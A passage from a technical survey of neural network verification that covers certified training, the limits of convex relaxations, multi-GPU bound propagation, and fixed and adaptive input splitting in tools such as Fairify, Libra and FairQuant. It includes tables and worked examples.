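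Training can greatly change a network's certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. The table gives results for a four-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, when each pixel value may change by up to 2/255.

| Training method | Use of intervals in training | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
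|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None, trains on attacked images | 81.2% | 0.001 | Not reported |
| COLT | None | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | Weak penalty | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | Applied to a small part of the box | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | Applied to the whole box | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

The first and last networks have the same architecture, but intervals are about a thousand times too wide on the first and only 1.25 times too wide on the last. Gaining this tightness lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points. With a verifier stronger than plain intervals, a network can get a good certified result without high tightness. IBP-R has the best certified accuracy in the table with a tightness of only 0.033. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences between rows mean little.

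These tightness values apply to boxes so small that no neuron is unstable, so they measure only the loss of cancellation, which symbolic bounds avoid. Mao and colleagues cite a figure of about 1% unstable neurons for the networks and box sizes typical in this literature, which helps explain why linear bounds do well there. That figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for regions that cover much of an input domain.

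Width and depth still affect certification differently when networks are trained with intervals. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that intervals could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell. Widening a seven-layer network from half to sixteen times its standard width kept raising that share, though by less each time. On test images, wider networks had higher certified accuracy in ten of the eleven settings they tabulate, but the gains were small, such as from 62.84% to 63.28% when they doubled the width of a network trained with SABR. These results are a reason to prefer width to depth when choosing a network to train with intervals.

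### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

In the two-input example, tuning the slope improved the bound from 1 to 2/3 but couldn't improve it further. Larger networks have the same limitation. Each of the methods above encloses every ReLU separately, using only that neuron's input z. The tightest enclosure of this kind is the triangle formed by the upper line, the zero line and the line z. Salman and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods, including some that look quite different, can't give better bounds than a linear program that uses the full triangle at every neuron.

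To see how much this limit matters, they solved that linear program exactly. This requires separate optimisations for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows part of the result for networks that classify handwritten digits and have just two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or would get wrong after some allowed change. An exact solver, limited to one hour per image, gives a range that must contain the true value. The last two columns give the upper bounds on robust error that the relaxations proved.

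| Training | Allowed change | True robust error | Best triangle bound | Fast linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With linear bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attacked images, at least 27% of the test images are robust but can't be certified by any method within the limit, however much computing time it gets. For the network trained with linear bounds, the figure is under 3%. The limit can therefore be severe even with only 200 hidden neurons, but its effect varies widely between networks of the same shape.

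A second experiment compared the largest radius the relaxations could certify with the smallest change an attack needed to fool the network. For the digit networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, the attack's smallest change was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius. This gap somewhat overstates how loose the relaxations are if the attack missed smaller changes that also work. The comparison also used only ten images from each dataset.

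Salman and colleagues point to several sources of looseness. Every unstable neuron adds some error, the triangles don't capture relationships between neurons in the same layer, and loose bounds in early layers make later bounds looser. The last is a particular problem for very deep networks.

Some methods get past the limit without splitting. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) treats neurons one at a time, but relaxes each as a function of all its inputs instead of only their weighted sum. In the two-input example, this replaces the second neuron's upper line with the tighter limit (x₁ + 1)/2, which lowers the bound on the output from 2/3 to 1/2. The fast version beat the best possible triangle bound in experiments.

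A verifier can also use constraints that relate several neurons to each other. Since x₂ is never negative in the example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most half of ReLU(2x₁). Adding this constraint lowers the bound to 0, the true maximum. Finding such constraints for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them only for a few neurons that look likely to benefit. They choose these neurons with rules that verifiers already use to decide where to split. When they added this method to the verifier Marabou, it solved 49% more queries and ran 17% faster. They tested it on fully connected networks for handwritten digits and compared it only with other methods inside Marabou, so the results don't show how it compares with α,β-CROWN.

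### When the pass does not fit in memory

On very wide networks, memory can run out before running time or loose bounds become a problem. The GPUs available in the 2025 competition had 16 or 24 GB, too little for the 26.8 GB peak that Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured on their widest network. Their June 2026 paper adapts two techniques from large-model training to spread bound propagation over several GPUs. All their tests used two Nvidia A40 cards with 48 GB each.

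Tensor parallelism splits both the weight matrices and the tables of coefficients between the GPUs. Each GPU does its part of every multiplication, and the partial results are then added together. This cut peak memory for the wide network almost exactly in half, to 13.5 GB per GPU.

The saving makes the bounds looser in deeper networks. Exact bounds for the hidden neurons would require a lot of communication between the GPUs, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of these neurons. They compared their bounds with those from ordinary CROWN on one GPU for three digit classifiers from the 2022 competition, all 256 neurons wide. With two layers, the bounds agreed to within rounding error. With four, the lower bound was off by up to 5.64, and with six by up to 792. The bounds remained sound, but an error that large would make almost any proof fail.

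Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights between the GPUs. Before processing a layer, each GPU collects the missing parts of that layer's matrix from the other, then deletes them afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as on one GPU, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Each GPU still holds the full coefficient tables, which limits how much memory this method saves.

| Width | Layers | Peak on one GPU | Peak per GPU on two | Saving |
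|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

At widths of 1,024 or less, the saving was negligible. The larger savings may also overstate the method's benefit. For four layers, Vorobyov and Ilyushin's formula predicts a saving of 12% to 21%, and they attribute the rest to single-GPU software overheads that the sharded version partly avoids. Better memory management on a single GPU might therefore recover some of that saving. Vorobyov and Ilyushin expect the benefit per added GPU to shrink, because the undivided tables would come to dominate memory use, but they did not test more than two GPUs.

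Neither technique solves the memory problem once α,β-CROWN starts splitting, because the tool then works on many cases at once and stores a separate set of slopes for each. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights take up 1.5 MB, while the slopes for 4,096 cases take up about 1.5 GB. Sharding the weights increased memory use by about 4 MB per GPU. A large image classifier with 95 MB of weights needed more than 4 GB for its slopes even though the verifier proved the property without splitting. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes between GPUs as the next step. Until then, the simplest remedy is to process fewer cases at a time. Going from 4,096 cases to 512 reduced the digit classifier's peak memory use from 1,537 MB to 212 MB.

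## Dividing the input into fixed pieces

When one pass over a region gives bounds that are too loose, the simplest remedy is to divide the region into a grid of smaller boxes and run a verifier on each box, with a time limit. Fairify, which Biswas and Rajan presented at a software engineering conference in 2023, follows this procedure closely. Its published results on 25 networks show what takes up the running time.

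### The property that Fairify checks

Fairify checks individual fairness. A network M violates this property if two inputs x and x′ differ only in one or more protected attributes but M(x) ≠ M(x′). Many of the networks have a single output y and predict one class if y is positive and the other if it is negative. For these networks, Fairify's formula only has to encode the condition that two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′, produce outputs with opposite signs.

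The tool also accepts two query variants. A relaxed query lets some unprotected attributes differ slightly, such as age by five years, and still requires the same decision. This requirement is stricter because more pairs count as similar. A targeted query covers only part of the domain, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate.

### From the whole domain to one solver call

Fairify divides an attribute that ranges from lb to ub into (ub − lb)/MS intervals, rounded up, where MS is the maximum interval size set by the user. It does not divide any attribute that a relaxed query allows to differ, because the two people being compared could then fall in different pieces. Fairify then shuffles the pieces so that a run that stops early has still checked pieces from different parts of the domain.

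One of the 16,000 pieces for a census network called AC3 covers people of any race, sex or marital status who are aged 80 to 89 and work 51 to 60 hours a week. In a piece this small, many neurons never switch on. Fairify finds them with interval arithmetic. If a neuron's weighted sum can't rise above zero, the neuron always outputs zero, so Fairify deletes (prunes) it. If the sum is always positive, Fairify keeps the neuron but drops its ReLU function.

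For each neuron that remains uncertain, Fairify uses a solver to check whether the weighted sum can be positive, given the limits on the previous layer. Biswas and Rajan report that this check finds more inactive neurons. This is puzzling because interval arithmetic is already exact for one weighted sum of values that vary independently, so the check can only help if the solver receives tighter limits than the interval step used.

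Fairify passes the pruned formula to Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a logical formula involving arithmetic can be satisfied. In the main experiment, Z3 had up to 100 seconds per piece. On the AC3 piece, pruning removed 86% of the 71 neurons, and Z3 found a counterexample in 21 seconds. It consisted of two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. The domain allows such people, though few exist.

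If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 randomly generated inputs and lists the neurons that never activate. It deletes those whose recorded values are small compared with those of active neurons, then gives Z3 another 100 seconds.

This second kind of pruning is not sound for the original network, because a deleted neuron might switch on for an input outside the sample. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network instead, and they measured no loss of accuracy from the deletions. Most pieces that the solver failed to decide on the first attempt also failed on the second. Biswas and Rajan report that 19% of second attempts produced an answer, while their main results, which show one protected attribute per dataset, list 48 successes in 182 attempts, or 26%.

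### The number of pieces and the cost of each

The total running time is the number of pieces multiplied by the average time per piece. The number of pieces is the product of the number of intervals on each input, as *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models of Nonlinear* (2018) sets out formally. Dividing each of d inputs into k intervals gives k^d pieces.

A fine grid is practical when the network has only two inputs. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) used 10, 20 and 30 intervals per input on a network with seven hidden neurons. The resulting grids had 100, 400 and 900 pieces, and each grid took between 0.06 and 0.14 seconds to process. With 13 inputs, as in the census data, cutting every range in half gives 8,192 pieces, and cutting each into ten gives 10 trillion. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels,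 halving every range would give about 10^236 pieces.

Adding neurons without changing the inputs leaves the grid the same, but each piece takes longer to verify. Every neuron left after pruning appears in both copies of the network, so r unstable neurons allow up to 4^r on-off patterns. Ten such neurons allow about a million patterns and twenty allow about a trillion, although a solver can rule out many of them together.

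The table shows nine of the 25 networks, trained on bank-marketing (BM), German credit (GC) and census (AC) data. The number of neurons left is calculated from the average share removed by sound pruning.

| Network | Neurons | Removed | Left | Average first solver call | Pieces tried | Pieces decided | Solved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM5 | 49 | 83% | 8 | 2.3 s | 510 | 508 | 99.6% |
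| BM7 | 145 | 92% | 12 | 8.3 s | 124 | 119 | 23.3% |
| BM4 | 318 | 91% | 29 | 17.1 s | 37 | 31 | 6.1% |
| GC2 | 114 | 78% | 25 | 97.2 s | 11 | 4 | 2.0% |
| GC5 | 138 | 59% | 57 | 75.3 s | 12 | 3 | 1.5% |
| AC9 | 12 | 19% | 10 | 2.3 s | 741 | 741 | 4.6% |
| AC10 | 20 | 27% | 15 | 62.1 s | 20 | 14 | 0.09% |
| AC11 | 40 | 11% | 36 | 100.1 s | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| AC4 | 221 | 67% | 73 | 100.6 s | 8 | 0 | 0% |

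The number of neurons left predicts solver time much better than the original size. Of the 25 networks, the ten with fewer than 12 neurons left averaged less than 18 seconds per first call. All of the other fifteen except BM4 averaged more than 40 seconds. BM7 has seven times as many neurons as AC10, but its pieces took about an eighth of the time.

AC9 has only 12 neurons, and Fairify decided every piece it tried, in an average of 2.4 seconds each including pruning. But the grid has 16,000 pieces, which would take almost eleven hours at that rate, so a half-hour run reached less than 5% of them.

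### Why pruning weakens as networks grow

Fairify can delete a neuron only if the interval computed for its weighted sum lies entirely at or below zero. Suppose the sum really ranges from −3 to −1. If interval arithmetic doubles the width of that range around the same centre, the result is [−4, 0] and Fairify still deletes the neuron. If it triples the width, the result is [−5, 1] and Fairify keeps the neuron. Interval bounds loosen as layers get wider, and the looseness compounds with depth, so Fairify can recognise fewer inactive neurons in the later layers of a large network.

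Biswas and Rajan acknowledge that pruning removes less when a network is both deep and wide. Their results allow a rough comparison by depth, because each dataset has a three-layer network and a seven-layer network of fairly similar size.

| Dataset | Three layers: neurons, removed, left | Seven layers: neurons, removed, left |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 117, 96%, 5 | 141, 79%, 30 |
| German credit | 114, 78%, 25 | 138, 59%, 57 |
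| Census | 121, 82%, 22 | 145, 59%, 59 |

The deeper networks have about 20% more neurons, but two to six times as many remain after pruning. They came from a different source, so training may explain part of the difference. A high removal rate may also mean that a network was larger than its task required. Pruning removed only 11% to 29% of the neurons in AC8 to AC12, five census networks with 10 to 45 neurons that other researchers had built for fairness certification.

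Smaller pieces make pruning more effective. When Biswas and Rajan reduced the maximum interval size for AC4 from 10 to 6, the share of neurons removed rose from 67% to 92%. With the time limits also doubled, Fairify decided 19 of the 24 pieces it tried, compared with none of eight before. But the AC3 piece described earlier has eight attributes cut into intervals, so shrinking those intervals from 10 to 6 multiplies the number of pieces by roughly (10/6)^8, or about 60, which would bring the total close to a million. The 19 decided pieces would then be about 0.002% of the domain.

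### Working out the time budget

In the main experiment, Fairify had 1,800 seconds for each network and 100 seconds for each solver call. If every call times out, it can attempt 18 pieces, or 9 if it makes a second call on each, and it decides none of them. In a partition of 16,000 pieces, that is 0.11% or 0.06% of the total.

The next table assumes that every piece needs the same time and ignores the cost of pruning and second attempts.

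| Time needed per piece | Decided out of 510 | Decided out of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100% | 11.3% |
| 10 seconds | 35.3% | 1.1% |
| 50 seconds | 7.1% | 0.23% |
| 100 seconds | 3.5% | 0.11% |
| More than 100 seconds | 0% | 0% |

When there are too many pieces to finish, doubling the time per piece halves the share that a run can decide, as long as that time stays within the limit. Beyond the limit, the share decided drops to zero. The certified share can't be higher than the share decided, so it drops to zero too. A modest increase in network size can therefore take the certified share from low to zero.

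Fairify tried nine pieces of AC11, which matches the calculation, and decided none of them. It tried only eight pieces of AC4 because pruning and other work added about 41 seconds per piece to the two solver calls. Raising the limit is not enough by itself, since each failed piece then uses more of the budget. With doubled limits and smaller pieces, Fairify again tried nine pieces of AC11 and decided none.

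Real pieces vary in difficulty, so the decline begins before a typical piece reaches the limit. On the 97-neuron network BM1, Fairify tried 75 pieces and failed on eight, which took about 1,600 of the run's 1,900 seconds. Z3 settled 66 pieces at the first call, in about two seconds each. At that speed, all 510 pieces would have fitted into the half hour.

### Results on all 25 networks

The networks had between 10 and 318 neurons. The table gives the range over the networks for each dataset.

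| Dataset | Networks | Pieces | Neurons removed | Average time per piece tried | Solved share | Median solved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 8 | 510 | 76–96% | 1.4–79 s | 3.1–100% | 24.7% |
| German credit | 5 | 201 | 59–78% | 1.0–174 s | 1.5–100% | 13.4% |
| Census | 12 | 16,000 | 11–82% | 2.4–242 s | 0–4.6% | 0.06% |

Counterexamples make up much of these shares. On GC1, the 13.4% came from 27 counterexamples and no proofs. If all pieces count equally, the highest certified share on any census network was 2.1%, on the 12-neuron AC9. A few of the proofs may have come from second attempts, in which case they apply only to a reduced network.

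Biswas and Rajan compared Fairify with a baseline that gave Z3 the original network and the whole domain. With a limit of 30 hours per network, the baseline settled only AC6, which has 45 neurons. Dividing the input without pruning the networks gave the same result, so on these networks, dividing the input helped because it allowed more pruning.

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) saw a related problem with the verifier Marabou in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*. For many possible splits, one or both halves took about as long to solve as the original query, or longer. They found that dividing inputs worked reasonably well on networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. In networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs, narrowing the range of one input fixes the state of few neurons.

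### Limiting both piece size and unstable neurons

Caterina Urban and colleagues built Libra, the fairness tool described in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, with a separate setting for each source of computational work. L is the smallest size a piece may have along any input, on a scale from 0 to 1. U is the largest number of unstable neurons allowed in a piece.

Libra starts with the whole input domain and bounds the neurons on each piece. If too many neurons are unstable, it halves the piece along one of the unprotected inputs, taking these in turn, so its partition is not strictly fixed. However, the minimum piece size, L, sets the finest possible grid in advance, and Libra never splits a piece because a fairness proof failed.

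Libra stops cutting a piece in one of three cases. If the bounds allow only one class, the piece is already fair. If at most U neurons are unstable, Libra works backwards from each class to find exactly which inputs lead to it, following both states of every unstable neuron. If the piece has reached size L and still has more than U unstable neurons, Libra sets it aside.

The paper illustrates this with a credit network that has two inputs, loan amount and age, and four hidden neurons. Age is the protected attribute, U is 2 and L is 0.25. All four neurons are unstable over the whole domain, so Libra halves the range of loan amounts. The lower half has one unstable neuron and needs no further cut, but the upper half has too many, so Libra halves it. This gives one piece with two unstable neurons and another that still has too many but can't be cut further. The backward analysis finds age bias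 for loan amounts between 0.54 and 0.75. Libra therefore proves 54% of the domain fair, finds 21% biased and leaves 25% unanalysed.

The researchers varied both settings on a credit-screening network with 17 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, using 12 processor cores. The shares below include regions that Libra analysed and found biased, so the certified share may be lower.

| Smallest piece (L) | Unstable neurons allowed (U) | With interval bounds | With DeepPoly bounds |
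|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 15.3% in 8 s | 69.8% in 3 min |
| 0.5 | 10 | 79.9% in 34 min | 96.9% in 44 min |
| 0.25 | 4 | 59.1% in 55 min | 98.3% in 14 min |
| 0.25 | 10 | 99.5% in 1 h 35 min | 100% in 35 min |
| 0.125 | 4 | 97.1% in 3 h 34 min | 99.99% in 19 min |
| 0.125 | 10 | 100% in 1 h 40 min | 100% in 29 min |

Allowing smaller pieces or more unstable neurons lets Libra analyse more of the domain, but usually makes the run longer. However, with interval bounds and the smallest pieces in the table, raising U from 4 to 10 more than halved the running time, because Libra could stop cutting sooner and the number of pieces that needed the slow backward analysis fell from 9,519 to 427.

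The share analysed fell on larger networks even with a larger budget. On census networks, with pieces no smaller than 0.5 and a limit of 13 hours, the highest share analysed was 100% with 10 hidden neurons, 89% with 20 and 37% with 40. The network with 40 neurons had four layers of ten, and one with 45 neurons in nine layers of five reached 50%, so the number of neurons alone did not determine the result.

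*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* argues that the size of the input region matters more than the size of the network. To test this, the researchers narrowed the region by adding conditions on age, race, work, marital status and occupation. The results below use symbolic bounds and are given as shares of the region tested.

| Hidden neurons | Whole domain | 1% of the domain | 0.009% of the domain |
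|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% in 1 h 29 min | 100% in 5 min | 100% in 3 min |
| 80 | 61.4% in 10 h 25 min | 99.3% in 4 min | 99.96% in 3 min |
| 320 | 24.3% in 9 h 42 min | 98.2% in 21 min | 99.94% in 4 min |
| 1,280 | No result in 13 h | 98.7% in 3 h 32 min | 99.95% in 25 min |

These results support the argument for small regions, though running time still rose on the largest network. They may not carry over to networks that need their full size. Adding neurons did not improve accuracy on this task, and in the larger networks Libra certified almost everything simply by showing that the network predicted the same class throughout a piece.

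### Parallel work, forecasts and partial answers

Fixed pieces are easy to share between machines because each can be analyzed without the results of the others. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) divided a system's possible starting states into 198,764 boxes, each an independent problem. For Libra, cutting the cores from 12 to 4 made runs take 2.6 times as long on average with interval bounds, close to the factor of 3 expected if the work were divided perfectly. With symbolic bounds the factor was 1.6, because fewer pieces needed the backward analysis, which benefits most from extra cores.

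Solving pieces in parallel saves less time when some take much longer than others. Wu and colleagues give the example of a query that can be split into two parts taking either 10 and 300 seconds or 150 and 160 seconds. Both splits require 310 seconds of total work, but two processors finish the first in 300 seconds and the second in 160.

A fixed grid also makes the total time easier to forecast, because the number of pieces is known before the run and, if the order is shuffled, the first pieces are a rough sample of the rest. Fairify averaged 25 seconds per piece on BM1, so trying all 510 would take about 3.6 hours. Based on the early results, it would probably decide around 89% of them. On AC1, a census network with 45 neurons, the average was 64 seconds, so a full run would take about twelve days on the same machine.

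An interrupted run still leaves usable results. Each soundly proved piece is a guarantee for the people it covers, and each counterexample points to a part of the domain where the network needs repair. If the user allows smaller pieces or more unstable neurons, Libra can return to the pieces it set aside.

A uniform grid wastes computation by cutting easy areas as finely as hard ones. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) measured this waste on a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons. Cutting only where the output bounds came close to the unsafe region required 3.67% as many pieces and 7.28% as much time as a uniform partition.

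## Splitting the input only where the proof fails

Adaptive input splitting splits a piece of the input only after a proof attempt on it fails. The number of pieces therefore depends on how the network behaves and is unknown before the run.

### Bound, close or halve

The verifier keeps a list of pieces, which at first contains only the whole region. It repeats four steps until the list is empty or time runs out:

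1. Take a piece from the list and bound the network's outputs over it.
2. If the bounds prove the property, close the piece.
3. If they don't, run the network on one or more inputs from the piece. If any of them violates the property, report a counterexample and stop.
4. Otherwise, choose one input, cut its interval in half and add both halves to the list.

When the list is empty, the closed pieces cover the region, so the property holds everywhere in it. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra et al., 2019) points out that a split never makes the result worse when linear programs compute the bounds, because the output sets for the two halves lie inside the set for the whole piece. Once every neuron in a piece is stable, the relaxation is exact, and the piece either satisfies the property or contains a counterexample.

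Adaptive splitting takes at most about twice as many passes as a verifier given the final pieces in advance. Each failed attempt replaces one piece with two, so a proof that ends with 1,000 verified pieces takes 1,999 passes, of which 999 are inconclusive.

### Choosing which input to halve

ReluVal, the tool by Wang and colleagues, halves the input with the largest smear value. For input k, this is

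s_k = U_k × Δx_k,

where Δx_k is the width of the input's interval and U_k is an upper bound on how steeply any output can rise or fall with that input anywhere in the piece. To find U_k, the tool multiplies weights backwards from the outputs. An active neuron passes its slope on unchanged, an inactive one passes on zero, and an unstable one passes on anything between the two, so the result is an interval of possible slopes.

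The input with the largest smear value isn't always the source of the looseness. Suppose the output is 10x₁ + ReLU(x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The smear values are 20 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so the rule halves the range of x₁. But symbolic bounds already follow x₁ exactly, and all the looseness comes from the unstable neuron. Halving the range of x₂ instead would make that neuron stable in both halves. Rubies-Royo and colleagues add that U_k may be far too high, or the network may reach this slope only in a tiny part of the piece.

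Their alternative uses shadow prices, which a linear-programming solver produces along with its answer. A shadow price measures how quickly a neuron's bounds would tighten if one side of the box moved inwards. They report that this method needs fewer splits and less running time than the gradient rule on the ACAS Xu networks.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, tested another rule for choosing splits in their verifier, CORA. The rule estimates how much each input contributes to the size of the computed output set, and it can choose to split on a neuron instead of an input. A simpler rule based on the network's gradient at the centre of the piece needed 8,581 pieces per ACAS Xu query on average, while the new rule needed 620. The average time fell less, from 1.8 to 0.8 seconds.

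### A hiring network with 30 pairs of applicants

FairQuant adapts the smear value to individual fairness, where each check involves two inputs. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, gender x₂ (0 for women and 1 for men) and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5. The two hidden neurons and the output are

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃),

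h₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃),

output = 0.2h₁ − h₂.

A positive output is a decision in the applicant's favour. Each of the 30 combinations of score and experience gives a pair of applicants who differ only in gender.

FairQuant bounds the output twice for each piece, once for women and once for men. If both ranges lie above zero, or both below it, every pair in the piece receives equal treatment and FairQuant certifies the piece. If one range lies above zero and the other below, every pair receives unequal treatment. Otherwise, the piece is undecided. Over the whole domain, the bounds are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include zero, so FairQuant has to split the domain.

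The two runs can have different active neurons and so different slopes, so FairQuant averages the slopes before computing the smear values. In this example, both runs have the same slopes. The first neuron is always active and the second is unstable, which gives a slope between 0.4 and 0.6 for the interview score and between −0.16 and 0.24 for experience. The smear value is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience. FairQuant therefore splits on the score, although experience has the wider interval. It never splits on gender, the protected attribute.

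| Step | Piece | Result | Pairs | Certified so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split | Scores 4 and 5 | Fair | 12 | 40% |
| First split | Scores 1 to 3 | Undecided, split again | 18 | 40% |
| Second split | Score 3 | Fair | 6 | 60% |
| Second split | Scores 1 and 2 | Undecided | 12 | 60% |

Calculating the output for every applicant shows that six of the 12 remaining pairs receive equal treatment and six don't, so further splitting could certify at most 80% of the domain. One pair is unequal only because a man's output of exactly zero counts as a rejection.

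### When to stop splitting

FairQuant limits how many times it can halve a piece. With a maximum depth of 20, the smallest pieces are about a millionth of the domain. From a shallower depth, such as 15, FairQuant also tests up to ten inputs in each undecided piece, along with their counterparts. If any input and its counterpart receive different decisions, FairQuant leaves the piece undecided and doesn't split it again.

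This early stop avoids up to 62 further analyses, the number needed to split one piece completely from depth 15 to depth 20. It lowers the certified share very little, because a piece at depth 15 covers about 0.003% of the domain, compared with about 0.5% for each piece in Fairify's German credit runs.

### Why the work gathers near decision boundaries

In the undecided part of the hiring network, the decision changes along two lines. When the second neuron is active, a woman's output is 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ and a man's is lower by 0.6. The output is therefore zero along x₃ = 3.75x₁ for women and along x₃ = 3.75(x₁ − 1) for men. Between these lines the network accepts a woman and rejects a man with the same score and experience, while outside them it treats both alike.

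If neither boundary touches a piece, FairQuant can decide it once the piece is small enough. If a boundary crosses a piece, at least one of the two output ranges includes both positive and negative values, so the piece stays undecided however small it is. This would happen even in a perfectly fair network, where the two boundaries would coincide. FairQuant finishes the areas away from the boundaries early and spends the rest of the run on ever smaller pieces along the boundaries.

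The number of boundary pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. The table shows the result of splitting to a depth of 20, assuming the splits are spread evenly over the inputs and the boundary crosses each column of pieces once, as a gently sloping surface would.

| Inputs | Halvings of each input | Pieces on the boundary | Share of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
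| 5 | 4 | 65,536 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 2 | 262,144 | 25% |
| 20 | 1 | 524,288 | 50% |

After the same number of halvings, almost the whole domain lies in pieces away from the boundary with two inputs, but half of it remains undecided with 20. Real runs can do better, because choosing splits by smear value concentrates most of them on a few influential inputs. Adaptive splitting loses much of this advantage if every input matters about equally.

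Properties with a positive margin don't have this problem, because small enough pieces always pass. The width of a computed output range is at most C times the longest side of the piece, where C is a constant that depends on the network. If the margin is m, the verifier can prove any piece whose sides are shorter than m/C. For d inputs that each range from 0 to 1, it therefore needs at most about (C/m)^d pieces. This worst case is still exponential in the number of inputs. Halving the margin multiplies it by 32 with five inputs and by 1,024 with ten.

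### Splitting the pieces that time out

A verifier can also split a piece when the solver runs out of time on it. Wu and colleagues built this approach, called Split-and-Conquer, into the verifier Marabou. The method divides the input region into a chosen number of pieces and gives each to a complete solver with a time limit. If the solver times out, the method divides that piece into N smaller ones and multiplies the time limit by F. With N = 2, F = 1.5 and an initial limit of 10 seconds, a piece that times out becomes two pieces with 15 seconds each, and pieces from the next split get 22.5 seconds each.

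The growing limit prevents the method from splitting forever, since a smaller piece isn't always easier to solve. An initial limit of infinity turns the method into a fixed partition. A short initial limit, a small F or a large N makes it split more aggressively.

When a run proves the property, fewer than 1 in N of the solver calls have timed out, because each timeout leads to N further calls. The timeouts can still waste more than 1/N of the running time, because a call that times out uses its full limit, while a successful one may finish in a fraction of it.

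Marabou can split the input by halving the widest interval, or it can run the network on samples to choose a better interval to halve. Neither rule helps much when there are hundreds of inputs, so Split-and-Conquer can also split on neurons.

### Discarding what the bounds already prove

A failed pass often proves the property on part of the piece. In the hiring example, FairQuant's first pass produced linear lower bounds on the output:

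- for women, 0.528x₁ − 0.017x₃ − 0.643
- for men, 0.578x₁ − 0.117x₃ − 0.793.

Both formulas are positive whenever the score is at least 2.39, whatever the applicant's experience. The first pass therefore already contains a proof for scores 3, 4 and 5, the same 60% that FairQuant certified by splitting twice and analyzing four more pieces. FairQuant loses this information because it reduces the formulas to a single range for each group. Two verification methods published in 2025 use such formulas to shrink a piece before splitting it further.

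Koller and colleagues represent each set as a zonotope, a centre plus a weighted sum of factors that each vary between −1 and 1. The input's factors also appear in the formula for the output, along with new factors for the relaxation error, so a condition on the output also constrains the input. In their example, an output equals 1 + β₁/2 − β₂/2, where β₁ and β₂ are the input's two factors, and outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. An unsafe input must satisfy β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1, which requires β₁ ≥ 0 and β₂ ≤ 0, so CORA can discard three quarters of the input box.

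The smaller box may give tighter bounds, which may let CORA shrink it further. CORA repeats this step eight times for each split piece, and if nothing remains, it has proved the property for that piece. CORA loosens the condition on the input to account for any relaxation error, so it never discards an unsafe input but can discard little when the bounds are very loose.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar step to α,β-CROWN and uses the formulas in two ways. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1, and the verifier has the lower bound x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 on an output that must not be negative. The property then holds wherever x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5, so only a small triangle remains to be checked.

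Relaxed clipping replaces this triangle with the smallest box around it. To find the new upper limit for x₁, it sets x₂ to 0, the value that allows the largest x₁, and gets x₁ ≤ 0.5. The limit for x₂ follows in the same way, so the box shrinks to a quarter of its area. The method then recalculates the ranges of the hidden neurons from their stored formulas. On one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per piece, while a full new pass could take 10 seconds.

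Complete clipping keeps the exact triangle when it bounds the hidden neurons. If a neuron computes x₁ + x₂, its upper bound is 0.5 over the triangle but 1 over the smaller box. Each neuron needs its own optimisation, so the method may select only the neurons likely to benefit most. With one constraint, the optimisation means finding the best single penalty for violating it, which takes little more work than sorting a list with one entry per input. With several constraints, the method adjusts one penalty at a time. Zhou and colleagues found this more than 880 times as fast as a commercial linear-programming solver restricted to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

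### Cutting at an angle

Halving one input at a time produces only cuts parallel to the axes, but the line where a neuron switches usually runs at an angle. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) shows how this can make bisection fail on a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, between 0 and 1. The network computes x + ReLU(y − x), which equals the larger of x and y. The property requires an output of at most 1, which holds with zero margin because the output can reach 1.

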